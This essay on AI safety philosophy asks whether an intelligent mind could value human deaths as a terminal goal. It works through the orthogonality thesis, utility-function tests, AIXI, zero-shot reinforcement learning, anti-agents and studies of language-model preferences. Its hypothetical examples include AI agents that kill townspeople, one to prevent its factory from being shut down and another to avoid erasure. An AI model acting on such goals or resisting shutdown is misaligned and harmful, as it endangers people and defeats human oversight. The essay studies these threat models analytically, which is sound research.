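# Whether a mind could value killing humans for its own sake, and what is known about possible terminal goals

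## What would it mean to value killing humans for its own sake?

To value killing humans for its own sake is to want people dead whether or not their deaths lead to anything else. Many killings are done for a further purpose, such as money or safety, and the killer would not want to kill without it. Philosophers and AI safety researchers discuss minds that would want the deaths anyway, largely because of the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If he is right, being intelligent does not rule out wanting human deaths as an end.

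### Ends, means and intelligence

A terminal goal (also called a final goal) is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps achieve another goal. In the 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of someone whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin, and he wants her to live. English uses the same verb for both, but his wish to give her penicillin depends on his belief that it will help her. If he became convinced that penicillin would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her, but he would still want her to live.

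The essay expresses the example as a calculation. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Here the number is 1 if the sister lives and 0 if she dies. Suppose the brother believes that she has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it. The expected utility of an action is the average of the outcome numbers, weighted by their probabilities, so giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it has one of 0.3. Penicillin does not appear in the utility function, so all its value comes from the brother's beliefs about these probabilities. A hostile terminal goal, one whose content is the death or harm of humans, would instead be a term in the utility function itself, and the total would rise when people died.

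An agent's other values can outweigh a terminal goal. The brother in Yudkowsky's example would let his sister die if saving her somehow destroyed the Earth. He would still value her life for its own sake, but other terms in his utility function would outweigh it. An agent could likewise have a hostile terminal goal and never kill anyone.

Someone can want a thing both for itself and as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Similarly, a killer might want a death both for itself and for the inheritance. The entry adds an awkward case, the "realizer" desire, in which the thing wanted is an instance of the goal rather than a step towards it. For example, if a fanatic's terminal goal is to obey his god, and he believes that the god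 commands a killing, he wants the killing as an instance of obedience. His goal is not hostile in the sense used here, because a different command would end his interest in killing.

The question is open only if "intelligence" has a narrow meaning. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A driver who knows every street in a city can get quickly to the hospital or the racetrack, but that knowledge does not settle which she should visit. Bostrom's best-known example of a strange goal is an AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips.

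The last term is "policy", a complete plan that fixes what an agent does in each situation. In a world where only the forecast varies, "take the umbrella if the forecast is for rain, otherwise leave it at home" is a policy. Two agents with different utility functions can behave identically in every situation anyone has observed, so behavior alone is an uncertain guide to goals.

### Three agents that kill

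Three hypothetical AI systems, one hostile, one strategic and one indifferent, each run a paperclip factory beside a town and release a gas that kills the townspeople. The hostile agent wants the deaths for their own sake. The strategic agent wants paperclips, and kills the townspeople because they were about to shut its factory. The indifferent agent also wants paperclips, and the gas is a by-product of its cheapest process.

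*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to begin telling them apart. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent, were that action also guaranteed to bring the outcome about. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have left the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway, so he intended to get the money. But he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

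This question separates side effects from what the agent intended, but it doesn't distinguish means from ends. For example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans as well as the coffee. A second question makes that distinction: would the agent still kill people if it could get the further benefit without their deaths?

| Agent | If an earthquake were about to kill the townspeople anyway | If the factory were safe from closure anyway |
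|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Holds back the gas | Releases the gas |
| Strategic | Holds back the gas | Holds back the gas |
| Indifferent | Releases the gas | Releases the gas |

The strategic agent may well be indifferent to human life too, in the sense that it gives deaths no terminal weight. The only difference is that its plan depends on the deaths. Ethicists draw the same distinction between two wartime bombers, neither of whom wants civilian deaths for their own sake. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while a tactical bomber hits a military target knowing that civilians will die.

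According to the encyclopedia, philosophers have no clear solution to the "problem of closeness", the difficulty of distinguishing means from side effects. The strategic agent's plan strictly requires only that the townspeople be unable to act, so one could call their deaths a side effect of disabling them with lethal gas. This matters little here, because the deaths are not an end on either description. A more serious difficulty arises when inferring motives from conduct. Joshua Knobe's experiments, summarised in the same entry, suggest that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, so observers of a massacre will tend to see more purpose in it than there was.

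Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems like the strategic and indifferent agents. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes this worry as "not malice, but indifference". The townspeople die in all three cases, but a remedy for one agent may not work on another. For example, protecting the factory from closure stops the strategic agent but not the other two.

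### A test with numbers

Paperclips make a convenient currency for measuring how much an agent cares about a death. Take an agent whose utility function is

U = (number of paperclips) + w × (number of human deaths)

where w is the terminal weight on one death. For an indifferent agent w is zero, for an agent that values human life it is negative, and for a hostile agent it is positive. Now offer a choice. Option A gives 10 paperclips and one death; option B gives 11 paperclips and no death. A is worth 10 + w and B is worth 11, so the agent picks A only if w is above 1. It has to pay a paperclip for the death, and an agent that cared about nothing except paperclips would never do that.

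The choice is informative because the agent gives up paperclips by killing. If option A yielded 12 paperclips, any agent with w above −1 would pick it, whether it was hostile, indifferent, or counted each death as a small loss. Killing is therefore poor evidence of hostility when it also gets the agent something else it values.

An agent that picks B may still value deaths. If w = 0.5, for example, it values each death half as much as a paperclip. Putting more deaths into option A makes the test more sensitive. With 100 deaths, the comparison is 10 + 100w against 11, and the threshold for w falls to 0.01. Decision theorists have a general result of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 work. Given enough pairwise preferences of a minimally rational agent, one can work out how strong each preference is.

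The test fails if the death also brings a hidden benefit. Suppose the victim is an opponent who would otherwise have stopped the agent from making h paperclips. Option A is now worth 10 + h + w, and the agent picks it whenever h + w is above 1. With h = 3, an indifferent agent chooses the death, 13 to 11. An agent with w = −1, which regards the death as a loss, chooses it too, 12 to 11. The choice depends only on the sum of h and w, so it doesn't show whether the agent values the death itself.

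We can fix this by giving both options the same benefit, so that option B also removes the opponent permanently, for example by exile. The indifferent agent then scores the death at 13 and B at 14, so it picks B. An agent with w = 2 scores the death at 15, so it still picks the death. Gloor (2015) argues more generally in *Means and Ends* that people mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one when the two usually occur together, and that thought experiments help by separating them. His example is a rare rodent species that has no effect on anything else. Anyone who still wants to save it values biodiversity for its own sake.

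The separation is hard to achieve because it has to hold in the agent's own beliefs. If the agent expects the exile to come back, the benefits aren't equal for it, even if the experimenter meant them to be. An agent that expects punishment for killing has a hidden reason not to kill, which can mask a positive w. Mixed motives add another difficulty. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and who would keep her money if only one of these reasons applied. A killer with w = 0.6 and h = 0.6 is similar, because the two together exceed 1 but neither does alone.

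Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this test on language models in *Utility Engineering*. They gave the models many pairs of outcomes, asked which outcome each model would prefer, and fitted utilities to the answers. They then used these utilities to compute exchange rates between lives. They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This suggests that the model weighted lives unequally, but does not indicate that it placed a positive weight on deaths. The fitted curves were also logarithmic, so each further unit of a good counted for less than the one before. If a hostile agent's utility had that shape, a single w would misdescribe it, and we would need to know how much it valued the thousandth death as well as the first.

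### What the agent might be after

"It wants to kill humans" can describe at least three different goals. The *Desire* entry illustrates this kind of ambiguity with Nora, who wants tea. Owning a cup of tea might satisfy her, or she might need to drink it, or to drink it soon. We would likewise need to know what would satisfy a wish for human deaths.

An agent might value the act of killing humans. Its utility function would then count only the people it had killed itself, so a flood that drowned a city would add nothing. If it learned that an earthquake was about to kill people it planned to gas, it would try to gas them first. Or it might value the number of human deaths from any cause. Deaths from the flood would then count as much as those it caused, and it would lose nothing by letting the earthquake kill people it could have gassed. Or it might value a world without humans. Deaths would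 then matter only as a means to that, and it could be content to prevent all births and wait. These goals would lead to very different behavior over time, because an agent needs living humans to add to a count of killings or deaths, but not to achieve a world without humans.

Wanting people dead is different from wanting the satisfaction of killing them. A sceptic might say that nobody could value any of these, because a killer really wants the satisfaction. Yudkowsky answers a parallel claim, that a mother who dies to save her son must have been after her own feeling of having done right. He replies that she has to imagine her son alive in order to aim at it, but her aim is still the living son and not the imagining. The same distinction applies to the killer. One could check which an agent wants by offering it a drug that produces the satisfaction, or a perfect illusion of the deaths. It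 would accept if it wanted the feeling and refuse if it wanted people dead.

### Do real minds have terminal goals?

All of this supposes an agent with a settled utility function, and humans may not have one. Yudkowsky himself thinks that the brain doesn't clearly distinguish terminal from instrumental values. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same sort of belief, although most people who hold the first do so because they hold something like the second. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek write in *Terminal Value* that nobody knows whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones, and that what people value is often contradictory and shifts over a lifetime. They also observe that something valued as a means can come to be valued as an end. Friendship and curiosity helped human ancestors to reproduce, and people now want them for their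 own sake.

The answer depends partly on what wanting is, which is disputed. On the most widely held theory in the *Desire* entry, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. A factory program could want deaths in that sense without feeling anything. On the rival theory, desire consists in dispositions to pleasure and displeasure, so a system with no feelings would have no desires, even if it killed people. The numerical test measures dispositions to choose, so it fits the action-based theory.

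Language models are a hard case under either theory. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences, with cycles (preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that this consistency amounts to having values. They wrote 100 seven-step ladders in which an outcome gets steadily better, and compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent values should never choose an outcome less often after it has improved. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met that standard on 41.3% of the comparisons, and on 58.6% when it reasoned before answering. The standard is strict, since a dip from 50% to 48% anywhere on a ladder counts as failure, but the result is still evidence against a single stable weight.

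A weight inferred from a system's answers to A-or-B questions may also have no effect on what it does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) studied seven models that made consistent choices, which a fitted utility function predicted with about 94% accuracy. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other pieces of writing, and promised that the best entry would bring about an outcome the model had ranked high, or one it had ranked low. Judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since urging them to try hard produced the better piece in 76.8% of comparisons. However, writing better is only one way to act on a preference, and Zhou and Ackerman cite other work in which preferences did predict the advice that models gave about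 donations.

The evidence is mixed. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that models' responses to gambles have become much more stable as the models have grown, and suggests that they increasingly choose by calculating expected value. That would bring them closer to the consistent agent of the numerical test, but a system can calculate the expected value of whatever quantity a question supplies without valuing that quantity.

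### Four senses of "could"

Doubts about whether any existing mind values killing humans purely for its own sake do not show that such a mind could not exist. But "could" has several meanings, and people arguing about this often switch between them.

Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. By this test a perpetual-motion machine is possible, but a married bachelor is not. "Paperclips plus two times deaths" is also logically possible, but writing down a utility function shows only that someone can describe the goal. It takes further argument to show that an intelligent mind could have it. Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, which rules out the perpetual-motion machine. It is buildable if someone has, or could get, a method for making it. A bridge across the Atlantic breaks no law of nature, but no engineer today could build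 one. Minds can also arise without a builder, as human minds did through evolution, so the practical question covers what natural processes and careless training might produce as well as what a designer could. Finally, something can be easy to build and still unlikely, like a life-size butter statue of every member of a parliament.

A claim in a weaker sense never establishes one in a stronger sense. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis makes nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal logically possible, but that it does not follow that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be practically easy. The *Instrumental Convergence* essay also separates "in principle" from "in practice", and adds that present methods can lead to an enormous variety of terminal goals, which researchers can hardly predict. Even if that is so, a wish for human deaths would be one possibility among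 a great many, and its probability would need a separate argument. Stronger claims do support weaker ones, so one confirmed case of a mind that values killing for its own sake would show that such minds are logically and physically possible, though not how often they occur.

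## Why think intelligence can serve any goal?

The main argument that a mind could value killing humans for its own sake starts from the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom claims that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph ("orthogonal" means at right angles), where every point is a possible agent.

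### Which goals the thesis covers

Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal counts as an agent's own only if it guides the agent's decisions, which may take processing power and perhaps intelligence. Also, a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), goes further and concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. A reasoner's Gödel statement is, roughly, a true sentence that the reasoner cannot prove, so this goal stays out of reach however much the agent improves. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, as well as goals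 so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to look up. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. The agent need not be able to achieve its goal. Armstrong thinks an intelligent agent could try to disprove modus ponens, the rule that "P" and "if P, then Q" together give "Q".

A wish for human deaths seems to pass both of Armstrong's tests. It doesn't mention the agent's intelligence, and people easily use the concepts "human" and "dead" every day, despite borderline cases. But the thesis covers "more or less any" goal, so a sceptic could accept it and still call this goal an exception. The sceptic would then need a reason that applies to killing in particular, for example that any sufficiently intelligent mind would see that killing is wrong and lose the wish to kill.

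### Existence and difficulty

Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak form of the claim from a strong one. The weak form, the existence claim, is that at least one possible agent makes paperclips because it wants them, since people can work out how to make them. The strong form, the no-added-difficulty claim, is that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own motives, because the only hard part is working out which actions lead to many paperclips. No agent could achieve an impossible goal, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. But killing people is feasible, so if the no-added-difficulty claim is true, an agent that wanted people dead could reason as well as one that wanted to cure them.

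The existence claim could be true even if the no-added-difficulty claim is false. Suppose that a mind could want human deaths only if it failed to see that its goal was pointless, and that the same failure made it bad at politics and medicine. Such a mind would still be possible, but people would have a much better chance of stopping it.

Neither claim implies that every design can take every goal. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that at least one agent be possible for each goal, and he points out that the thesis applies to kind AIs as well as murderous ones. If someone could tell us how to be nice in exchange for a billion dollars, there could also be an agent that was nice without being paid.

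Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, also distinguish a weak thesis from a strong one, but define them differently. In their weak version, for more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal, there is some environment in which the two are compatible, while in their strong version the two are compatible in every environment. The most important feature of an environment here is which other agents are in it. Miller et al. accept the full thesis for an agent far more powerful than everyone around it, because it has no need to please anyone. But an agent that has to deal with a few powerful neighbours, or with a crowd of equals among whom the slightest disadvantage is fatal, might rewrite its own goals to win trust or resist threats.

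So an objection to "the strong orthogonality thesis" may not apply to the claim Yudkowsky defends under that name. For example, planning a massacre might take no special kind of reasoning, as the no-added-difficulty claim implies, but an agent known to want massacres could still come to ruin if its neighbours were armed and suspicious.

### Possible and probable

The likelihood claim, that real processes for making minds often produce goals unlike ours, doesn't follow from the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be paired with almost any goal. Intelligent minds could nearly always have similar goals even if almost every other pairing were possible. Similarly, people of almost any height can have almost any weight, but tall people tend to be heavier.

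Critics charge that defenders of the thesis switch between these claims. When someone objects, they defend the modest claim that hostile or alien minds are possible, which is hard to refute. Then they draw conclusions that need the likelihood claim, or even the claim that intelligence and goals have no statistical relationship. The word "orthogonal" encourages this, because statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated". *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes a later formulation by Bostrom in which intelligence and final goals are "independent variables", with some caveats. To a statistician, two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't help you predict the other, and Bostrom's 2012 arguments about possible agents don't establish that. Armstrong's wording is also ambiguous. He writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals, which could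 mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible or that intelligence is a poor predictor of goals.

The reading matters because people infer from it that a new superintelligence will almost certainly be dangerous. They argue that if goals are independent of intelligence, it could have any of an enormous number of possible goals, only a tiny fraction of which are compatible with human life. This assumes that a mind's goal is picked at random from all possible goals, but nobody makes minds that way.

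The charge is right about that inference, but the main texts are more careful. Armstrong expects that a specific team will build the first advanced AIs, using specific methods and probably aiming for a narrow range of goals. For designers, he sees the thesis mainly as a warning that intelligence will not guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the similarly modest claim that training a very capable system "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goals. Bostrom thinks we may be able to predict a superintelligence's goals, for instance from what its designers wanted or from the human brain they copied.

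*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts the existence claim but disputes the likelihood claim. It concedes that reason alone cannot force a goal on a mind, but argues that competition would favour agents whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open. If this is right, we should expect to find such agents after a long period of competition, but a mind that wanted human deaths would still be possible.

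### The space of possible minds

One argument for the existence claim is based on how many possible minds there are. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different to us, but their brains had the same layers, kinds of neuron and chemistry. In the space of all possible minds, the two would be close together, and all of humanity would form a small cluster around them.

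Yudkowsky supposes that a million bits are enough to describe a mind, which gives 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible descriptions, a number with 301,030 digits. Each description is another chance to find a mind that wants human deaths for their own sake, and one such mind would disprove the claim that none do. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the general point that a claim about all possible AIs is much more doubtful than a claim about at least one.

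Yudkowsky admits that the argument would work equally well for any other property of a mind. That is a serious weakness, because some properties are impossible. There are infinitely many even numbers above 2, but none is prime, because all of them are divisible by 2. If some fact about intelligence likewise ruled out a terminal wish for human deaths, no million-bit mind could have that wish, however many such minds there are. The argument doesn't show whether there is such a fact.

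The argument is good at weakening intuitions that come from knowing only human minds. One such intuition is that nothing so clever could want something so pointless, and another is that a powerful machine would hate us. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists had given the aliens the desires of human men. Hatred of a rival group is also a motive we know from our own species. An artificial mind might have no in-group loyalty or resentment, in which case a wish to kill would have to come from something else.

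### Swapping the utility function

A stronger argument is based on how an agent might make decisions. Suppose a planning program runs the paperclip factory, which stands beside a town of 1,000 people. The program predicts the outcome of each available policy, scores each prediction and carries out the policy with the highest score. The table shows its predictions for three policies and their scores under three utility functions.

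| Policy | Predicted paperclips | Predicted survivors | Score if U = paperclips | Score if U = paperclips + survivors | Score if U = deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the factory with filters on its chimneys | 900 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 | 0 |
| Run it without filters | 1,200 | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 600 |
| Stop production and gas the town | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |

The agent that values only paperclips removes the filters, because that gives 1,200 paperclips. The agent that values a survivor as much as a paperclip keeps the filters, and the agent that values only deaths gasses the town. All three use the same predictions and the same rule for choosing, and differ only in the formula for the score, so they are equally intelligent in Bostrom's sense. With the mixed utility function from the earlier test, paperclips + w × deaths, the program would gas the town only if w were above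 2.5.

Armstrong thinks the thesis is trivially true for agents built this way, since a programmer could replace one utility function with another. The example also supports the claim that changing the goal adds no difficulty, because "count the deaths" is no harder to compute than "count the survivors", and the agent searches for the best policy in the same way.

All this assumes a design that keeps goals and predictions separate. Armstrong observes that neural networks, evolved programs and humans do not have a separate slot for a utility function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that classical decision theory assumes the separation, whereas evolution made intelligence "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. What the factory program learns could likewise depend on its goals. If its only goal had ever been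 to make paperclips, it might have learned a great deal about wire and nothing about lungs. Its predictions would then have no column for survivors, and it would be bad at killing people even if "deaths" were put into its utility function.

This objection shows that changing an agent's goal may make it lose some of its skill, but not that it could never relearn the skill, or that nobody could build an agent with broader knowledge. Whatever its goal, an agent that runs a factory among people also has reason to learn about them, because they can close the factory.

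Engineers have built systems that come close to the swappable design. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, which is normally present from the start and shapes everything the system learns. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a "zero-shot" variety, in which the system first learns about its environment without any reward. The user then supplies a reward function, and the system acts on it without further training.

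In one such method, the agent learns two functions. The forward function F summarises where an action leads, and the backward function B summarises how the agent can reach each state. When the user supplies a reward function r, the agent multiplies B by r at each state in a sample and averages the results to get z, a list of numbers that represents the task. It then combines F with z to estimate each action's value, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Rewards for leaving a maze and for reaching a dead end would give different values of z, but F and B would stay the same.

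Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, tested several methods on simulated tasks. The forward-backward method did best. Given a good store of past experience, it reached 85% of the performance of agents trained on the reward itself. The 15% shortfall comes from keeping the goal open, and it would apply to a harmless goal too. The separation between goal and ability is also incomplete. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the method can in theory represent any reward function, but that its training still uses sample values of z because the best way to act depends on the reward. These results show that a swappable goal is practical for small systems in simulated worlds, but not whether the most capable minds could have one.

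### AIXI

A mathematical definition of an ideal agent, called AIXI, takes the swap to its limit. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent that lives for m cycles. In each cycle k it takes an action a, and its environment returns an observation and a reward r. With most of the indices left out, the rule for choosing an action is

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

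The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that could be the agent's world, taking in the agent's actions and putting out observations and rewards. The sum on the right covers all programs that fit a given history. ℓ(q) is the length of a program in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple worlds count for more than complicated ones. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating "max" and Σ go through the remaining cycles in order. Each Σ averages over what the world might return, and each "max" picks the best action in response. "Arg max" means AIXI takes the action with the highest result.

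For example, suppose that AIXI's experience has ruled out all but two programs, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80%. AIXI has one action left. A red button gives a reward of 5 if the shorter program is the true one and 0 otherwise, which averages 4. A blue button gives 2 if the shorter program is the true one and 10 otherwise, which averages 3.6, so AIXI presses the red button.

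AIXI's formula places no limit on what the rewards are for. Armstrong argues that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, so we could give AIXI a reward for every human death. By one formal standard, no agent could be more intelligent than AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, although another agent may do better in a particular environment. Hutter lists as an open question whether pure reward maximisers would be "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers" or friendly.

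But nobody can run AIXI. It would have to consider infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever finish their output. Hutter calls it limit-computable, which means that a program could get closer and closer to the right action, but there would be no way to confirm that it had found it. A version with limits on time and program length, AIXI-tl, is computable but would still take far too long. The approximations run by 2012 learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man. Yudkowsky replies that nobody has given a reason why a practical counterpart should exist for an agent that maximises happiness but not for one that maximises paperclips. That is fair, but it relies on the lack of a known obstacle.

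AIXI is also a poor model of a mind that values killing for its own sake. It maximizes reward, and deaths would only be a means to that. If it could tamper with the device that counts the deaths, it would have no reason to prefer real ones, like the killer who would be happy with a perfect illusion. Yudkowsky makes the related point that AIXI-tl can care only about its sensory input.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the rewards with a utility function over the agent's whole history. This allows many more goals, but the history consists of the agent's actions and observations, so a murderous agent would still value only the deaths it observed. Some utility functions also have no best policy. For example, an immortal agent might plan a single massacre in a town that grows every year without end. It could always kill more people by waiting another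 year, but it would kill no one if it waited forever, so every plan is worse than some other plan.

Armstrong offers a way to avoid the problem with the senses. He imagines a "Laplace's demon", a being outside the universe that can compute the future from the laws of physics, paired with an obedient agent inside it. The demon predicts deaths themselves rather than sensor readings, so the pair could aim at deaths. To argue that an agent with this goal could exist in our world, he then imagines a super-agent that uses unlimited resources to design the best ordinary agent for its goal. Whatever it designs must be possible. However, the best design for causing deaths might be a virus, which has no mind. The argument works only if causing as many deaths as possible takes intelligence and the designed agent would itself have to want the deaths.

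### Paying for paperclips and for deaths

Yudkowsky has a simpler argument for the no-added-difficulty claim. Imagine that aliens credibly offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no trouble asking how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that would produce many. We would also remember to eat so that we could keep making them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would ask the same questions, so he concludes that it could be at least as good at making paperclips as we would be for money.

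The same argument applies to killing. Suppose a dictator pays an assassin for each death. The assassin has to predict how many people each plan would kill and search for one that would kill many. The money gives him a reason to work this out, but it doesn't help him do it. A killer who wanted the deaths for their own sake would face the same task.

This also deals with the objection that a single-minded agent would lack useful drives such as curiosity. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser does not value science for its own sake, but it studies electromagnetism if it expects the knowledge to lead to more paperclips. Likewise, an agent that wanted only deaths could study medicine, keep its promises for years or repair its own hardware if it expected these things to lead to more deaths later.

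The payment argument is weakest when it moves from an agent that is paid to kill to one that wants to kill. The assassin still has an ordinary human mind and wants money for the sake of other things. The thought experiment replaces these motives with a wish for deaths and assumes that the rest of the mind still works. Yudkowsky says he would be wrong if an agent could want paperclips only because of a defect that hid the goal's pointlessness from it and also made it less intelligent, since an agent paid to make paperclips would then have an advantage. He also accepts that any special difficulty in continuing to want the goal would count against the thesis. The payment argument therefore shows that planning to cause deaths takes no special kind of intelligence, but it doesn't rule out that wanting deaths would damage other parts of the mind.

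### Borrowed intelligence

Armstrong describes how two systems could be combined into a superintelligent killer. The first is an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including the consequences of decisions. The second is a human-level AI whose goal is to cause human deaths. It asks the oracle how many people would survive each plan it considers, then carries out the plan with the fewest survivors. Together, the two systems act as a superintelligence with the second AI's goal.

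Anyone who denies that such a superintelligence is possible has to say that one of its parts is impossible or that the parts wouldn't work together. It is awkward to deny that the oracle is possible, because every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions. Someone who denied it would have to believe that only minds with certain goals can have this skill.

The denier could more easily reply that the oracle would refuse to answer or would mislead the killer. This reply requires the oracle to have goals of its own and to work out what its answers are for. Another limitation is that the human-level AI has to think of plans before it can ask about them, so it might never ask about the most effective one unless the oracle also suggested plans. If a human-level mind can have a hostile terminal goal, the oracle makes it plausible that a superhuman one can too. But the argument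 assumes that such a human-level mind is possible, and Armstrong supports this assumption by appealing to the wide range of human motives, which he thinks we could copy into machines.

Some of Armstrong's other combinations make a system kill people without clearly giving it killing as a goal. In one, a planning program's main goal is to keep existing, and a second program counts human deaths and erases the planner if there are too few. The planner then uses all its intelligence to kill people. It would stop if it were safe from erasure, so its killing is strategic, like that of the agent that gassed the town to keep its factory open. If we treat the two programs as a single agent, we could say that it has a hostile goal, since one part of it measures success in deaths. Armstrong expects that a humanlike planner would eventually come to share that goal, as some hostages come to side with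 their captors.

Another of Armstrong's tricks starts with an AI that loves humanity. Someone promises it a large enough reward that it pursues almost any goal they name for one day. At the end of the day, they switch it off without giving the reward and start again with a fresh copy. This produces a policy that serves a goal the AI doesn't have. Armstrong admits that such tricks may feel weaker than his other arguments and may not work on every AI.

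### What a denier has to accept

Armstrong also lists what someone would have to accept if they denied that an intelligent agent could have a particular goal, such as killing as many humans as possible. They would have to accept that no efficient program with this goal can exist in the real world. It would follow that a being with unlimited intelligence and resources would fail if it tried to design one, and so would a human society that spent a million years trying. No rich and determined society, human or alien, could achieve the goal by its own efforts. Neither reinforcement learning nor evolution could ever produce an efficient agent that pursued it.

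Armstrong says that the later items on this list follow from the first, so they are not seven separate arguments, though they sound extraordinary, especially the claim that a determined human society could not organise mass killing. Someone with a good reason to think that no such program can exist would accept the rest too, just as we accept that a million years of research will not produce an even prime above 2. The example of a society is also weak evidence, because its members could organise mass killing out of fear or greed. Armstrong himself suggests a threat as one way of motivating them to design the program. We know from such cases that groups can kill efficiently, but that is different from wanting deaths for their own sake.

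Armstrong separates two ways of denying that intelligence can serve any goal, both about superintelligent AIs that humans build. "Convergence" means that all of these AIs would end up with one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" means only that there are large categories of goals that none of them could have. Most of his argument is against convergence. He asks, for example, how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. He accepts that his argument works less well against incompleteness. This matters here because someone who thinks that no superintelligence could want human deaths needs only incompleteness to be true. The possible goals of superintelligences could be hugely varied, from counting sand grains to composing music, and still not include a wish to kill.

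### Anti-agents

The "anti-agent" comes closest to malice among the ways Armstrong widens the range of goals. Its only aim is to thwart one particular agent. He thinks vengeful people are already something like this, and that we would only need to take the tendency further to get an anti-agent. The target need not be alive. He imagines an anti-agent laying waste to a dead enemy's country because the enemy would have hated to see it destroyed.

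In the simplest version, we put a minus sign in front of the target's utility function. Suppose the target wants as many people as possible to survive. It scores the three factory policies 1,000, 400 and 0, so the anti-agent scores them −1,000, −400 and 0. The anti-agent therefore chooses the third policy and gasses the town. The anti-agent of the paperclip maximiser makes the same choice, but only because that policy yields the fewest paperclips. The anti-agent of the killer keeps the filters on and saves everyone. If an agent's design lets us swap its utility function at all, it is hard to see why it would work with a formula but not with the same formula with a minus sign. Anyone who thinks such a design could protect people therefore has some reason to think it could also seek their deaths. This possibility doesn't make a reversed goal likely.

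Whether an anti-agent values deaths for their own sake depends on how it represents its target. Suppose the target values human lives. If the anti-agent holds a fixed copy of the target's utility function with the sign reversed, it would keep wanting people dead even if the target came to want them dead too. If it instead tracks what the target currently wants, it would start protecting people as soon as the target turned against them. It would then have wanted the deaths only as instances of opposing the target, just as the fanatic killed because he believed his god had commanded it.

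## Could reason or moral knowledge rule out such a goal?

Someone could accept that intelligence can serve a huge variety of goals and still expect a very intelligent mind to conclude that killing people is wrong and stop wanting to do it. This assumes that the mind would come to believe killing is wrong and that the belief would change what it wants. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume denied that a belief alone could change what someone wants.

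### Belief and desire

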